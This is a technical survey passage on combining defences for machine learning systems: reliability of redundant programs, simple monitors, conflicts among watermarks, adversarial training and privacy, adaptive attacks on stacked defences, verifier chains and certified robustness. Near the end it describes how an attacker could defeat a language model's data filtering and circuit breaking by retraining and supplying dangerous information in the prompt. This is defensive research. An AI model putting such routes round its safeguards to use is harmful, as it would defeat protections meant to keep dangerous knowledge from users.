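Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student's program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To be accepted, each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random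 inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

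The number of joint failures varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them too. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. A system that needed only one of the two to be right would have been no more reliable than the Virginia program alone. The worst program in the experiment failed on 9,656 inputs, but on none of the 71 inputs where another program failed.

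The shared mistakes mostly came from parts of the problem that were hard for everyone, and working separately doesn't prevent such mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. More than one programmer missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

Knight and Leveson had studied one small problem, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works.

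A recent repetition supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and again found many shared failures. Single versions failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed on an average of 131. Voting therefore removed about two thirds of the failures, which is useful, but the groups would have averaged less than one failure in a million if the versions had failed independently.

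*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a broader study by Nogueira and colleagues, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

These experiments ran random or prepared tests on programs, not attacks on defences. But the reason for the shared failures probably applies to defences too. Two filters built on the same language model, or two defences trained on the same images, are likely to have trouble with the same inputs.

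### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

Multiplying probabilities is legitimate in one special case, which Littlewood and Rushby analysed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

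Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. A demand is an occasion on which the reactor has to shut down. Let pA be A's chance of failure on a randomly selected demand, and let pB be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one possible demand would defeat it. The argument is as follows:

1. The whole system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect it never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
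3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands at once. Knowing that it is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

This gives

probability of system failure ≤ pA × pB.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of demands, or one in 10,000. If B were instead known to fail on 10% of demands, you couldn't multiply the two figures without knowing how the failures overlap, because B might fail on every demand that A fails on. The system would then still fail on one demand in 1,000.

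The bound holds only if either channel can make the system safe by itself. It also assumes that assessors know both probabilities, but in practice they have to estimate them, and one misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of a common fault, which gives a bound of about C + pA × pB. In the example, the bound is 0.00011 when C is 0.00001. If C is 0.01, the bound rises to about 0.01, and improving B would hardly change it.

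The bound also holds only for randomly selected demands. An attacker selects demands on which A fails, so pA no longer applies. In the worst case, A fails on every demand the attacker chooses, and the bound rises to pB, or 0.1 in the example. This still has some value, since it means a 90% chance that B has no flaw for the attacker to find.

### Verified networks and simple monitors

A verified network used as channel B may still be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish a valid proof from perfection, since a proof shows that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. A network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% is known to be imperfect, because counterexamples and ordinary errors have already been found among the remaining images. Its pB is therefore 1, and the bound is no better than for channel A alone.

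The ACAS Xu networks come closer, because their proofs cover whole ranges of flight situations. But a network would qualify only if its proved properties ruled out every failure that matters, and nobody has shown that they do for these prototypes.

A simple monitor is more promising. Littlewood and Rushby recommend small programs that check a complex system's behaviour against a few properties taken directly from its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe. In the email assistant, a policy could block mail to any address the user hasn't approved. The policy takes a few lines of ordinary code, and an engineer could plausibly prove that it has no faults. The bound would then cover mail to unapproved addresses, but not false statements in mail to approved ones.

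The monitored property also has to match the danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

A monitor for road signs is hard to build for a similar reason. To check whether the classifier has missed a sign, the monitor has to recognize the sign, which is the classifier's own task.

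### Two lines of evidence

The third argument is about confidence in a claim rather than protection. An assessor might accept a system more readily after both extensive tests and a proof, because the two have different weaknesses. The tests may rely on a faulty oracle (the procedure that decides whether each answer was right), and the proof may rely on a faulty specification.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an expert judging the claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The expert starts with beliefs about the system, the oracle and the specification, and updates them after all the tests succeed and the system passes verification. The table shows the expert's confidence in the claim for three sets of starting beliefs.

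| Tests without failure | Confidence from tests alone | From verification alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,602 | 88% | 88% | 95.5% |
| 19,921 | 70.76% | 67.02% | 67.03% |
| 10,006 | 99.96% | 96.59% | 96.71% |

In the first row, the second line of evidence reduces the doubt from 12% to 4.5%, whereas multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. Even the reduction to 4.5% depends on a favourable assumption. The expert thinks there is a 10% chance that the oracle and the specification are both wrong, but the expert's separate doubts about them would imply 17.5% if the two faults were independent. With 17.5%, Littlewood and Wright's formula gives a doubt of about 7%. If the faults tend to occur together and the chance of both is 25%, the doubt is about 9%.

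In the second row, nearly 20,000 successful tests add almost nothing to the verification result. In the third row, a successful verification lowers the confidence that the tests had produced. This can happen because the expert in that example was almost sure that the system had some fault, however small, so the system had only about a 1% chance of passing verification if the specification was correct. The model also assumes that any system will pass if the specification is wrong. A pass therefore raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%.

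Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the starting beliefs in that example look unrealistic, and they leave open whether real experts would ever reason this way. But in machine learning, it is reasonable to be similarly suspicious of a surprisingly good result, because it may come from a faulty verifier or a broken attack.

It helps to look for evidence that doesn't all depend on the same assumption. Attacks and proofs that both use a budget of 8/255 can support each other on whether a network withstands changes of that size, but neither helps show whether real attackers will stay within that budget. A test with printed stickers, which doesn't assume the budget, would probably add more.

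### The case for one well-tested technique

Developers can reasonably prefer to put all their effort into one technique. If one filter misses 10% of attacks and adding a second reduces that to 6%, improving the first filter so that it misses only 5% is better than adding the second. Littlewood and Wright raise the same question about evidence when they ask whether to split a budget between testing and proof or spend it all on a larger test.

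Extra techniques are also expensive. In conventional software, N independent versions cost about N times as much as one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), although language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing them. AI can also make a second defence cheaper to write, but the developer still has to run it, maintain it and test it against attackers.

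Techniques can interfere with each other, and more components create more ways to fail. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can even make a system less reliable. Two filters that each block 2% of legitimate mail may block up to 4% together, and users may respond by switching one off. Engineers also sometimes weaken a safeguard to reduce false alarms. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate component monitored the fuel level, but its warning had no effect unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms.

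A single technique is also easier to evaluate. Attackers can concentrate on one target, and the results accumulate over the years, as they have for adversarial training. Five techniques can form 26 combinations of two or more, and each may need its own adaptive attack. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures when failure rates are very low. If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 trials and their failures are independent, both should fail together about once in 100 million trials. Checking that directly would take hundreds of millions of trials.

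Dung and Mai reply that a single technique is unlikely to be safe enough when a failure would be catastrophic. This is convincing if the best available technique still misses one attack in ten and nobody knows how to improve it much further. The choice of second technique still matters. Another filter built on the same language model may add little, whereas requiring the user's approval for mail to new addresses works differently and is easy to test separately.

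## Do combined techniques keep their strength?

Some experiments combine defences against different risks to test whether each still works alongside the others. For example, a company might want its road-sign classifier to withstand adversarial examples and also to carry a hidden watermark, so that the company can recognize stolen copies. Other experiments combine defences against the same attack to test whether together they stop it more often than the best one does alone.

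Results from one setting don't carry over to the other. A watermark and adversarial training can leave each other intact without making any attack harder. Two email filters can also keep their full strength but add little to each other if, as in the earlier example, they miss the same emails.

### Predicting conflicts between defences

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, surveyed research on eight kinds of defence, including adversarial training, watermarks and privacy protection. These form 28 pairs, and they found no published work on 14 of them. Since testing every pair takes a lot of computing, they devised Def\Con, a set of rules for predicting whether two existing defences will conflict. A developer who applies defence A and then defence B proceeds as follows:

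1. Check whether A and B act at the same stage, which can be before, during or after training. If they do, go to step 2. If not, go to step 3.
2. If B changes the whole model or all the training data, predict a conflict, because B will probably overwrite what A did. If B changes only particular images or answers, or nothing at all, predict no conflict.
3. Check whether A relies on a weakness that other defences try to remove. Many watermarks, for example, rely on a backdoor, which is a pattern that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever it appears in an image. If A relies on no such weakness, predict no conflict.
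4. If B removes that weakness, on purpose or as a side effect, predict a conflict. Otherwise predict none.

An older, simpler rule treats two defences as compatible if they act at different stages and incompatible if they don't. Duddu's team compared this rule with Def\Con by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method identifies correctly. On eight pairs with published results, Def\Con scored 90% and the simpler rule 40%. On thirty pairs that the team tested, the scores were 81% and 36%. Def\Con's score rose to 86% when the team found settings that removed one of the unexpected conflicts.

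The simple rule is a very weak baseline. Calling every pair compatible would score 50%, so 50% is a fairer figure to compare with 86%. After the change of settings, 23 of the thirty new pairs were compatible and seven conflicted. Def\Con identified all 23 compatible pairs and five of the seven conflicts. Those five conflicts all involved a backdoor watermark followed by a defence that removes backdoors, so the experiment mostly confirms one rule about one mechanism. The eight published pairs aren't an independent test either, because the team drew on earlier studies while designing the rules.

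The team also didn't test ten pairs in which both defences act during training. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all of them, including adversarial training with privacy protection.

### Erased watermarks and lost robustness

The experiments used small images of clothing and faces. To add a watermark, the team put a white square of 5 by 5 pixels on a tenth of the training images and gave those images a chosen label. An owner can later test whether a suspect model gives that label to images with the square. The table compares some defences alone and in combination.

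| Combination, in order | What the team measured | Clothing: alone, combined | Faces: alone, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, then fine-tuning on clean images | Watermark recognized | 99.9%, 10.2% | 100%, 46.9% |
| Watermark, then pruning | Watermark recognized | 99.9%, 71.3% | 100%, 0% |
| Adversarial training, then pruning | Empirical robust accuracy | 76.6%, 46.0% | 37.4%, 0% |
| Adversarial training, then watermarked answers | Empirical robust accuracy | 76.6%, 80.4% | 37.4%, 42.0% |

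Fine-tuning and pruning (removing some of the network's parameters) can both get rid of backdoors that an attacker has planted, but neither can distinguish them from the owner's. With ten types of clothing, chance would give about 10%, so the 10.2% result means that watermark was gone.

The third row is one of the conflicts that Def\Con missed. On the face images, pruning removed all the robustness that adversarial training had added, and clean accuracy returned to the undefended network's 80.3%. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the parameters that store the backdoor overlap with those that provide robustness. Def\Con's rules cover overwriting only when both defences act at the same stage, but a later stage can evidently overwrite an earlier one too. Developers also prune networks to fit them onto small chips, so anyone putting a road-sign classifier into a car should measure its robustness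 again after any such step.

The last row shows a way to have both a watermark and robustness. The owner leaves the model unchanged and falsifies about one in 500 of the answers it gives to users. A thief who trains a copy on those answers will reproduce the false ones too.

Adversarial training can also erase a watermark. It teaches a network that small changes to an image shouldn't change the answer, but a backdoor watermark relies on a small change to do so. The white square changes pixels by more than the usual budgets allow, so the training objective doesn't guarantee that the watermark disappears. Szyller and Asokan found in earlier experiments that it usually does. Researchers have also avoided the problem by making the watermark from adversarial examples with a larger budget than the one used in training. The network then learns to ignore changes up to its training budget but still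 reacts to the watermark.

The conflict with privacy has a different cause. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the model, so that outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular person's data was used. Developers usually achieve it by shortening each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adding random noise to every update. Adversarial training relies on the hardest version of each image, which tends to produce a large gradient, so shortening probably removes much of what the network should learn from it. Hayes, Balle and Kumar found in 2022 that models trained with both methods did worse on new data. According to Strobel and Shokri, adversarial training also shifts a network's decision boundaries in a way that can help an attacker work out which records were in the training set.

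Several teams have achieved both robustness and privacy by rewriting the training objective so that it includes attacked images and still satisfies the privacy guarantee. A developer who only switches on two standard tools shouldn't expect the same result.

### Seven hundred combinations

In *Landseer* (May 2026), Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues tested combinations of defences instead of predicting how they would perform. They started with 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code, four worked only on tabular data, and six had unfixable faults. The team could reproduce the remaining 14 and built 11 of them into a common test system. Anyone combining defences from the literature can therefore expect that many will not run.

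The team then ran about 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 photographs with ResNet-20, a small image classifier. It ignored changes of less than 2% in a defence's score, called changes between 2% and 5% moderate, and called larger ones severe. When the team checked whether it had reproduced a published defence, it accepted differences of up to 3% because results commonly vary that much between runs. Some of the moderate conflicts may therefore be due to chance.

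The most useful results concern stage and order:

- Removing unusual images before training went well with adversarial training, and both defences scored higher. Removing backdoors after training conflicted with it, as in Duddu's experiments.
- A watermark survived the removal of unusual images before training, but not the removal of backdoors after training.
- The order of watermarking and removing unusual images made no difference when the team used only those two defences. Once it added adversarial training, watermark scores were much better if the unusual images had been removed first.

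The last result is a problem for any method that checks defences two at a time. Def\Con breaks larger combinations into pairs, and a pairwise check would have found nothing wrong with either order. A filter applied after watermarking probably discards some of the marked images, leaving enough for ordinary training to learn the watermark but too few for adversarial training, which works against it.

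Sharma and colleagues also compared their results with earlier work on 15 pairs. They agreed with at least one earlier study on 13, but contradicted Def\Con on three:

- Adversarial training conflicted with fingerprinting, a way to recognize a stolen model by its behaviour without altering it.
- Differential privacy also conflicted with fingerprinting.
- Adversarial training conflicted with tools that explain a model's answers.

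Differences in method may account for some of this. For the last pair, the two teams used different explanation tools, datasets and networks. But Duddu's own figures are less favourable than the verdict of "compatible" suggests. When the team added adversarial training, the error of the explanations rose from 0.12 to 0.22 on the clothing images, although it fell on the face images. When the team also added watermarked answers, the robustness and the watermark both survived, but the explanations became much worse, with the error on clothing reaching 0.96.

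Some of the Landseer results are hard to accept. In one set of combinations, adding fingerprinting or an explanation tool to five other defences greatly improved measured robustness. Neither tool changes the model, so neither can have made it more robust. Variation between runs or a quirk of the test system seems a more likely cause. The privacy results come from a very weak setting, a privacy budget of 50, where lower numbers mean more privacy. Duddu's team used budgets of 1.36 and 2.89. A conflict at 50 would probably be worse at a budget low enough to protect privacy.

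More than 95% of the combinations that included a defence applied before or during training showed interference. The term covers improvements as well as losses, so this figure is not a failure rate.

### Stacking defences against one attack

How well combined defences resist an attack depends largely on whether the attacker knows about all of them. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) examined three combinations of weak defences to see whether any formed a strong one. Two consisted of parts designed to work together, and the third combined three unrelated detectors. An attacker who took every part into account defeated all three combinations with small changes to the images.

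Each defence in a combination adds a condition that an adversarial image has to meet, such as fooling the classifier or not triggering a detector. If all the parts have usable gradients, the attacker adds these conditions into a single quantity and searches for an image that satisfies them all. More conditions leave fewer suitable images, but an image has so many pixel values that some usually remain.

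That result is almost ten years old, but later tests have had similar results. Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 were ensembles of several networks, and, as described earlier, adding a new defence to adversarial training often reduced robustness. Many language-model safeguards that had done well against fixed collections of attacks have also failed against adaptive attacks.

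Landseer contains an apparent counterexample, in which adversarial training combined with MagNet, a 2017 defence that cleans up images with a second network, had a much higher robustness score than either had alone. But the paper doesn't name the attack behind the score, and Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet the year it came out with an attack designed against it. Unless someone repeats the test with an attack that targets both defences, the improvement is weak evidence that the two should be combined.

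### Choosing a defence for each input

Instead of applying every defence to every input, a system can pick one. Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, did this for intrusion detection, where a classifier decides whether network traffic is harmless. They proceeded as follows:

1. They prepared ten defended versions of the classifier, several of them with adversarial training.
2. They altered traffic records with nine kinds of attack.
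3. For each altered record, they noted which defence handled it best.
4. They trained a small selector to predict the best defence from the record itself.

In use, the selector passes each record to one defence. This takes about 1 millisecond, compared with about 25 for running all ten. The table gives average F1 scores, which balance missed intrusions against false alarms. "Best in hindsight" is the score a selector would get if it always picked the right defence.

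| Dataset | Best single defence | SAGE | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 76.2% | 85.0% | 93.4% |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 59.5% | 61.4% | 83.3% |
| X-IIoTID | 80.3% | 84.9% | 95.9% |
| Edge-IIoTset | 79.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% |

The gains of 2 to 9 points are worthwhile but far from the paper's headline improvement of 201%. That figure is the average percentage increase across nine attacks on WUSTL-IIoT, the dataset with the smallest gain in points. Nearly all of it comes from one attack, on which the best single defence scored 2.1% and SAGE scored 40.5%, an increase of 1,800%. SAGE also beat the best single defence by 3 to 6 points on unaltered traffic, which is a more solid advantage.

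Chen and colleagues trained the selector on attacks of one strength and tested it on the same attacks at other strengths. This is a fairly easy test, particularly because the training and test sets seem to contain the same traffic records, altered by different amounts. When they left whole types of attack out of training, scores on those types could fall sharply, in one case on WUSTL-IIoT from 36.2% to 1.0%. The averages fell by no more than 6 points because most of the attacks in the test had still been included in training. An attacker would have no reason to use only those attacks.

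The experiment included no attacks on the selector. An attacker who knows how it works needs to find only one record that the selector sends to a defence that will miss the attack, whereas filters in a row force the attacker to get the same input past all of them. Choosing among ten defences may therefore give an attacker ten sets of weaknesses to explore. The evidence so far supports SAGE against ordinary variation in known attacks, but not against attackers who adapt.

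### Chains of verifiers

Verifiers combine much better than defences do, because a proof from one verifier remains valid whatever the others find. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (February 2026) run a fast verifier on every image and a slower, more precise one only on the images the fast one couldn't prove robust. An image counts as certified if either verifier succeeds, so certified accuracy is at least as high as with the better of the two alone.

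They tested this on two small networks for handwritten digits, each with 500 hidden neurons, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The slow verifier certified 88% of images on both networks but took 329 minutes per image on average. The fast one certified 42% on one network and 82% on the other, in negligible time. With the chain, certified accuracy stayed at 88% on both.

On the first network, 58% of images still need the slow verifier, which cuts the time from 329 minutes to 191, a saving of 42%. On the second network only 18% need it, which saves 82%. These two figures assume that the remaining images take no longer than average. Hard images may well take longer, which would reduce the saving. Maleki and colleagues saved up to 89.5% by also running the slow verifier in stages, starting with a simplified version.

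A chain can also certify more images than either verifier alone. In another example, the fast verifier certified 14% of images and the slow one certified a different 22%, for a total of 36%. The slow verifier often failed to finish its calculation, even on images that the fast one certified easily.

Combining attacks with the proofs further narrows the range of possible robust accuracy. On the second digit network, PGD found adversarial examples for 12% of the images and the verifiers had certified the other 88%, so the true robust accuracy on those images is exactly 88%. On the first network, PGD succeeded on 10%, so 2% remain undecided.

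However, a chain accepts the mistakes of every verifier in it. If two faulty programs each issue false proofs for 1% of images, a chain of both may issue them for up to 2%. An auditor who runs two verifiers to guard against faulty software should therefore certify an image only if both verifiers prove it robust, although this means certifying fewer images. The experiment also doesn't show how much a chain would help with the best current verifiers, since hours per image is very slow for a network of this size.

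### Training for attacks and proofs at once

The digit networks also show why developers mix adversarial and certified training. The slow verifier proved robustness for the same share of images on both networks, so they were about equally robust. But the fast verifier proved it for almost twice as many images on the network trained with the same kind of bounds that verifier uses. Training can make a network's robustness easier to prove without making the network much more robust.

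The mixed loss described earlier, a weighted average of the loss under attack and the loss under interval bounds, is designed to achieve some robustness and some verifiability. A network that is robust but hard to analyse still has a high loss under interval bounds, so training pushes it towards a form that verifiers can handle.

Adding provable bounds to adversarial training involves a compromise. By the CIFAR-10 figures given earlier for 8/255, the leading adversarially trained network withstands attacks on about 75% of images, while the best mixed network can't be robust on more than about 37%. Differences in network size and training data probably account for part of the gap, and attacks may overstate the leader's robustness. Even so, a developer who chooses the mixed loss gives up a great deal of ordinary accuracy to gain proofs on about a third of images. That trade-off makes sense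 for a system that has to come with proofs.

### Two safeguards in a language model

The clearest case of safeguards that complement each other comes from a language model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep people from using openly available models to obtain dangerous biological knowledge. An attacker who has downloaded such a model can retrain it, so safeguards outside the model are no help. The team combined two measures inside it:

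- **Data filtering** removes documents about biological threats before training, so the model never learns their contents.
- **Circuit breaking** trains the finished model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful material.

Filtering held up well against retraining. Filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about biological threats. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if an attacker supplied it in the prompt, for example from a search engine. Circuit breaking helped against that attack, although an attacker could undo it with a little retraining.

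Each safeguard therefore covers a gap that the other leaves. Combining them made the attack longer, but an attacker could still succeed by retraining the model to remove the circuit breaking and then supplying the information in the prompt to make up for the filtering. Testing each safeguard only against the attack it was designed for would not have revealed this weakness.

### From small image models to other systems

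Most of these experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards, on images no larger than 48 by 48 pixels. When Duddu's team tried a table of census data, only four of its eleven defences could be applied. These formed two usable pairs, both compatible as predicted, but two pairs are too few to establish that the rules work on data other than images.

The percentages are unlikely to carry over to other systems. A large model has more capacity, so it might have room for both a watermark and robustness where a small one doesn't. It might also behave worse in ways that nobody has measured. The reasons for the conflicts are more general, because a step that removes something an earlier defence depends on will cause trouble in any system. For example, if an email assistant labels text from strangers as untrusted and another component later shortens the mail and drops the labels, a policy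 that relies on them stops working, even though both components do what their developers intended.

Def\Con's questions are therefore a useful checklist for finding such problems early, even where its accuracy is unknown. A "compatible" result is less useful than a warning, because the rules failed to flag two of the seven conflicts in Duddu's experiments. The developer still has to measure every defence again in the finished system, with the defences in the order they will run.

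Verifiers can be chained safely as long as each one is correct, and this reasoning applies to a network of any size. Safeguards that block different routes of attack, such as filtering and circuit breaking, are worth combining if someone also tests attacks that use both routes in turn. The evidence supports fewer combinations of defences against a single attack, and there is little support for combining weak defences against the same small changes to an image. A developer with time for only one more experiment would learn more from an adaptive attack on the whole combination than from adding another defence.

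## Can the results of different techniques be compared?

Suppose two suppliers each offer a road-sign classifier, and both tested on the same images with the same perturbation budget. Model A classifies 70% of the images correctly under attack, but its supplier has proved nothing. Model B manages only 45% under attack, but its supplier has proved that 40% of the images get a right answer that no allowed change can alter. (Both models are invented.)

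A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so it is between 0% and 70% for model A and between 40% and 45% for model B. These ranges overlap, so the figures don't establish which model is more robust.

A buyer who expects only attacks like those in the test should prefer A, while one who has to guarantee a minimum should prefer B, because A's guaranteed minimum is zero. For other buyers, the choice depends on how likely a better attack is. If a new attack would reduce A from 70% to zero, A has the higher average as long as the chance of such an attack is below about 36%. Even then, a buyer who couldn't survive a total failure might choose B.

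### Real pairs of models

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) provide real pairs of this kind in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They first trained a network adversarially, then trained a second network of the same design to give attacked images the scores that the first gave the clean versions, adding interval bounds to the loss.

| Images and budget (ℓ∞) | Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
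|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | adversarial | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| Digits, 0.3 | certified | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

On the digits, the certified network is definitely more robust, if only slightly. It withstands every allowed change on at least 93.98% of the images, while the other network does so on at most 93.83%. On CIFAR-10 the ranges overlap, as they do for A and B.

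The zeros are rough estimates because the team stopped testing after the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Even if the verifier could prove robustness for a quarter of a network's images within that limit, it would fail on all ten images in a random sample about 6% of the time.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, as Maleki and Adibi's tests on digit networks showed. A low figure may therefore reflect only a poor match between the verifier and the way the network was trained.

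### When the bounds don't fit together

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy bound the same quantity only if both are shares of the same images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 84.22%. Attacks succeeded on 41.31% of the images it had classified correctly. A supplier could truthfully say that the network withstood 58.69% of attacks or that its robust accuracy over all images was 49.43%, but only the second figure can be compared with a certified accuracy.

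*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports gaps of up to 30 points between robustness under attack and certified accuracy. Part of the gap arises because the attack figure excludes inputs that the classifier already got wrong without an attack, while the certified figure counts them as failures. The certificates also used only 200 noisy copies per input, which makes their bounds conservative, and they cover ℓ2 changes, whereas the attacks used an ℓ∞ budget. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how robust the classifier is.

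A faulty certifier can make the lower bound wrong altogether. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, give the details of the handwritten-digit demonstration mentioned earlier. They trained an ordinary network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before. But the certifier now computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small, and it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 digits. (That is about 87%, and not a larger share than the certifier reported, as Brau and colleagues have it.)

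True robust accuracy was therefore at most about 12%, far below the supposed minimum. An auditor who finds that certified accuracy exceeds accuracy under attack for the same images, norm and budget can conclude that at least one of the figures is wrong.

### Converting between norms

Results for different norms are harder to compare. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for converting a guarantee from one norm to another. For an input with d values, a certified ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

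r / √d.

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees a smaller ℓ∞ radius, because an ℓ∞ attacker may change every value at once. If each of d values changes by t, the ℓ2 distance is t·√d, and the guarantee holds only while this is no more than r. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.009, or 2.3/255. Guaranteeing 8/255 this way would require an ℓ2 radius of about 1.7.

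Converting an ℓ2 guarantee to an ℓ∞ guarantee weakens it more for larger images. At the usual ImageNet resolution, with about 150,000 values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.33/255. Stored pixel values change in whole steps of 1/255, so the converted guarantee covers no ℓ∞ attack on a stored image.

A guarantee at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to a radius of 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into a single input value. On CIFAR-10, converting a guarantee from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ and back shrinks its radius by a factor of 55.

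These conversions give only worst-case guarantees, and the model may do much better, but they are enough to show that some apparent rankings are meaningless. In Jung and Szyller's experiments, a smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 66.07% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, while an adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 49.43% under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These scores don't show that the smoothed network is more robust, because an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 guarantees robustness only up to about 1.2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

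The meaning of a certified radius also depends on the dataset. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 could contain all the other images in one dataset and none in another. A supplier can help by stating how far apart typical images of different classes are.

### Other definitions of robustness

Researchers also disagree about what has to stay the same when an input changes. The usual definition requires the same answer. Suppose a classifier gives "stop sign" a score of 52%, and a small alteration lowers it to 48%, so that another sign scores higher. The classifier fails, although its scores hardly changed. If the alteration raises the score from 55% to 95%, the classifier passes, but it would fail a definition that limits how much the scores may change. A Lipschitz bound is stricter still, since it allows only smaller changes in the scores for smaller alterations.

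Another choice is whether to measure robustness in the worst case or the typical case. Probabilistic robustness is based on how likely a random change within the budget is to alter the network's answer. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) ranks CIFAR-10 networks by one such measure, tower robustness. The best network had a guaranteed score of over 90.6%. A network trained with Small-Box, a certified training method, had one of the lowest scores, which the paper attributes to its tuning for worst-case proofs. But in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, where the method is listed as SABR, its certified accuracy at 2/255 is 63.61%, within 1.5 points of the best.

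Neither ranking is wrong. A company could reasonably use the probabilistic ranking if it is worried about dirty lenses, though dirt isn't the same as random noise. It needs the worst-case ranking if it is worried about attackers.

An overall score can also hide which mistakes a model makes. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) observes that the harm of a mistake depends on both the original class and the class that replaces it. Its training method uses a table of how harmful each possible confusion is. Two road-sign classifiers may both withstand 45% of attacks, but a buyer should not treat them as equal if one fails by confusing speed limits of 80 and 90 and the other by missing stop signs.

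### What the defences cost

The techniques also use different resources at different times:

| Cost | Where it is high | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training passes | Adversarial and certified training | With M attack steps, about M + 1 times ordinary training for adversarial training and M + 2 for the mixed loss |
| Memory for bounds | Certified training and verification | Bounds on every layer, in addition to the network itself |
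| Repeated predictions | Randomized smoothing | About 100,000 runs for one certificate |
| Verification time | Formal verification | About 73 hours for the certified CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, after 7 hours of training |
| Lost clean accuracy | Certified training | 19.9 points below the adversarially trained network of the same design at 8/255 |
| Staff effort | Verified software | About ten times the work of writing the program |

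The training and verification figures come from Melis and colleagues. The estimate of staff effort comes from Tobler and colleagues, who write about software in general. There is little other evidence on staff effort, although it may be the largest cost for a small company.

Certified training doesn't always take longer than adversarial training. At a perturbation size of 8/255, Melis and colleagues used a single attack step, so each update needed a little over three times as much computation as an ordinary one, compared with about eleven times for adversarial training with ten steps. But they also had to train the first network.

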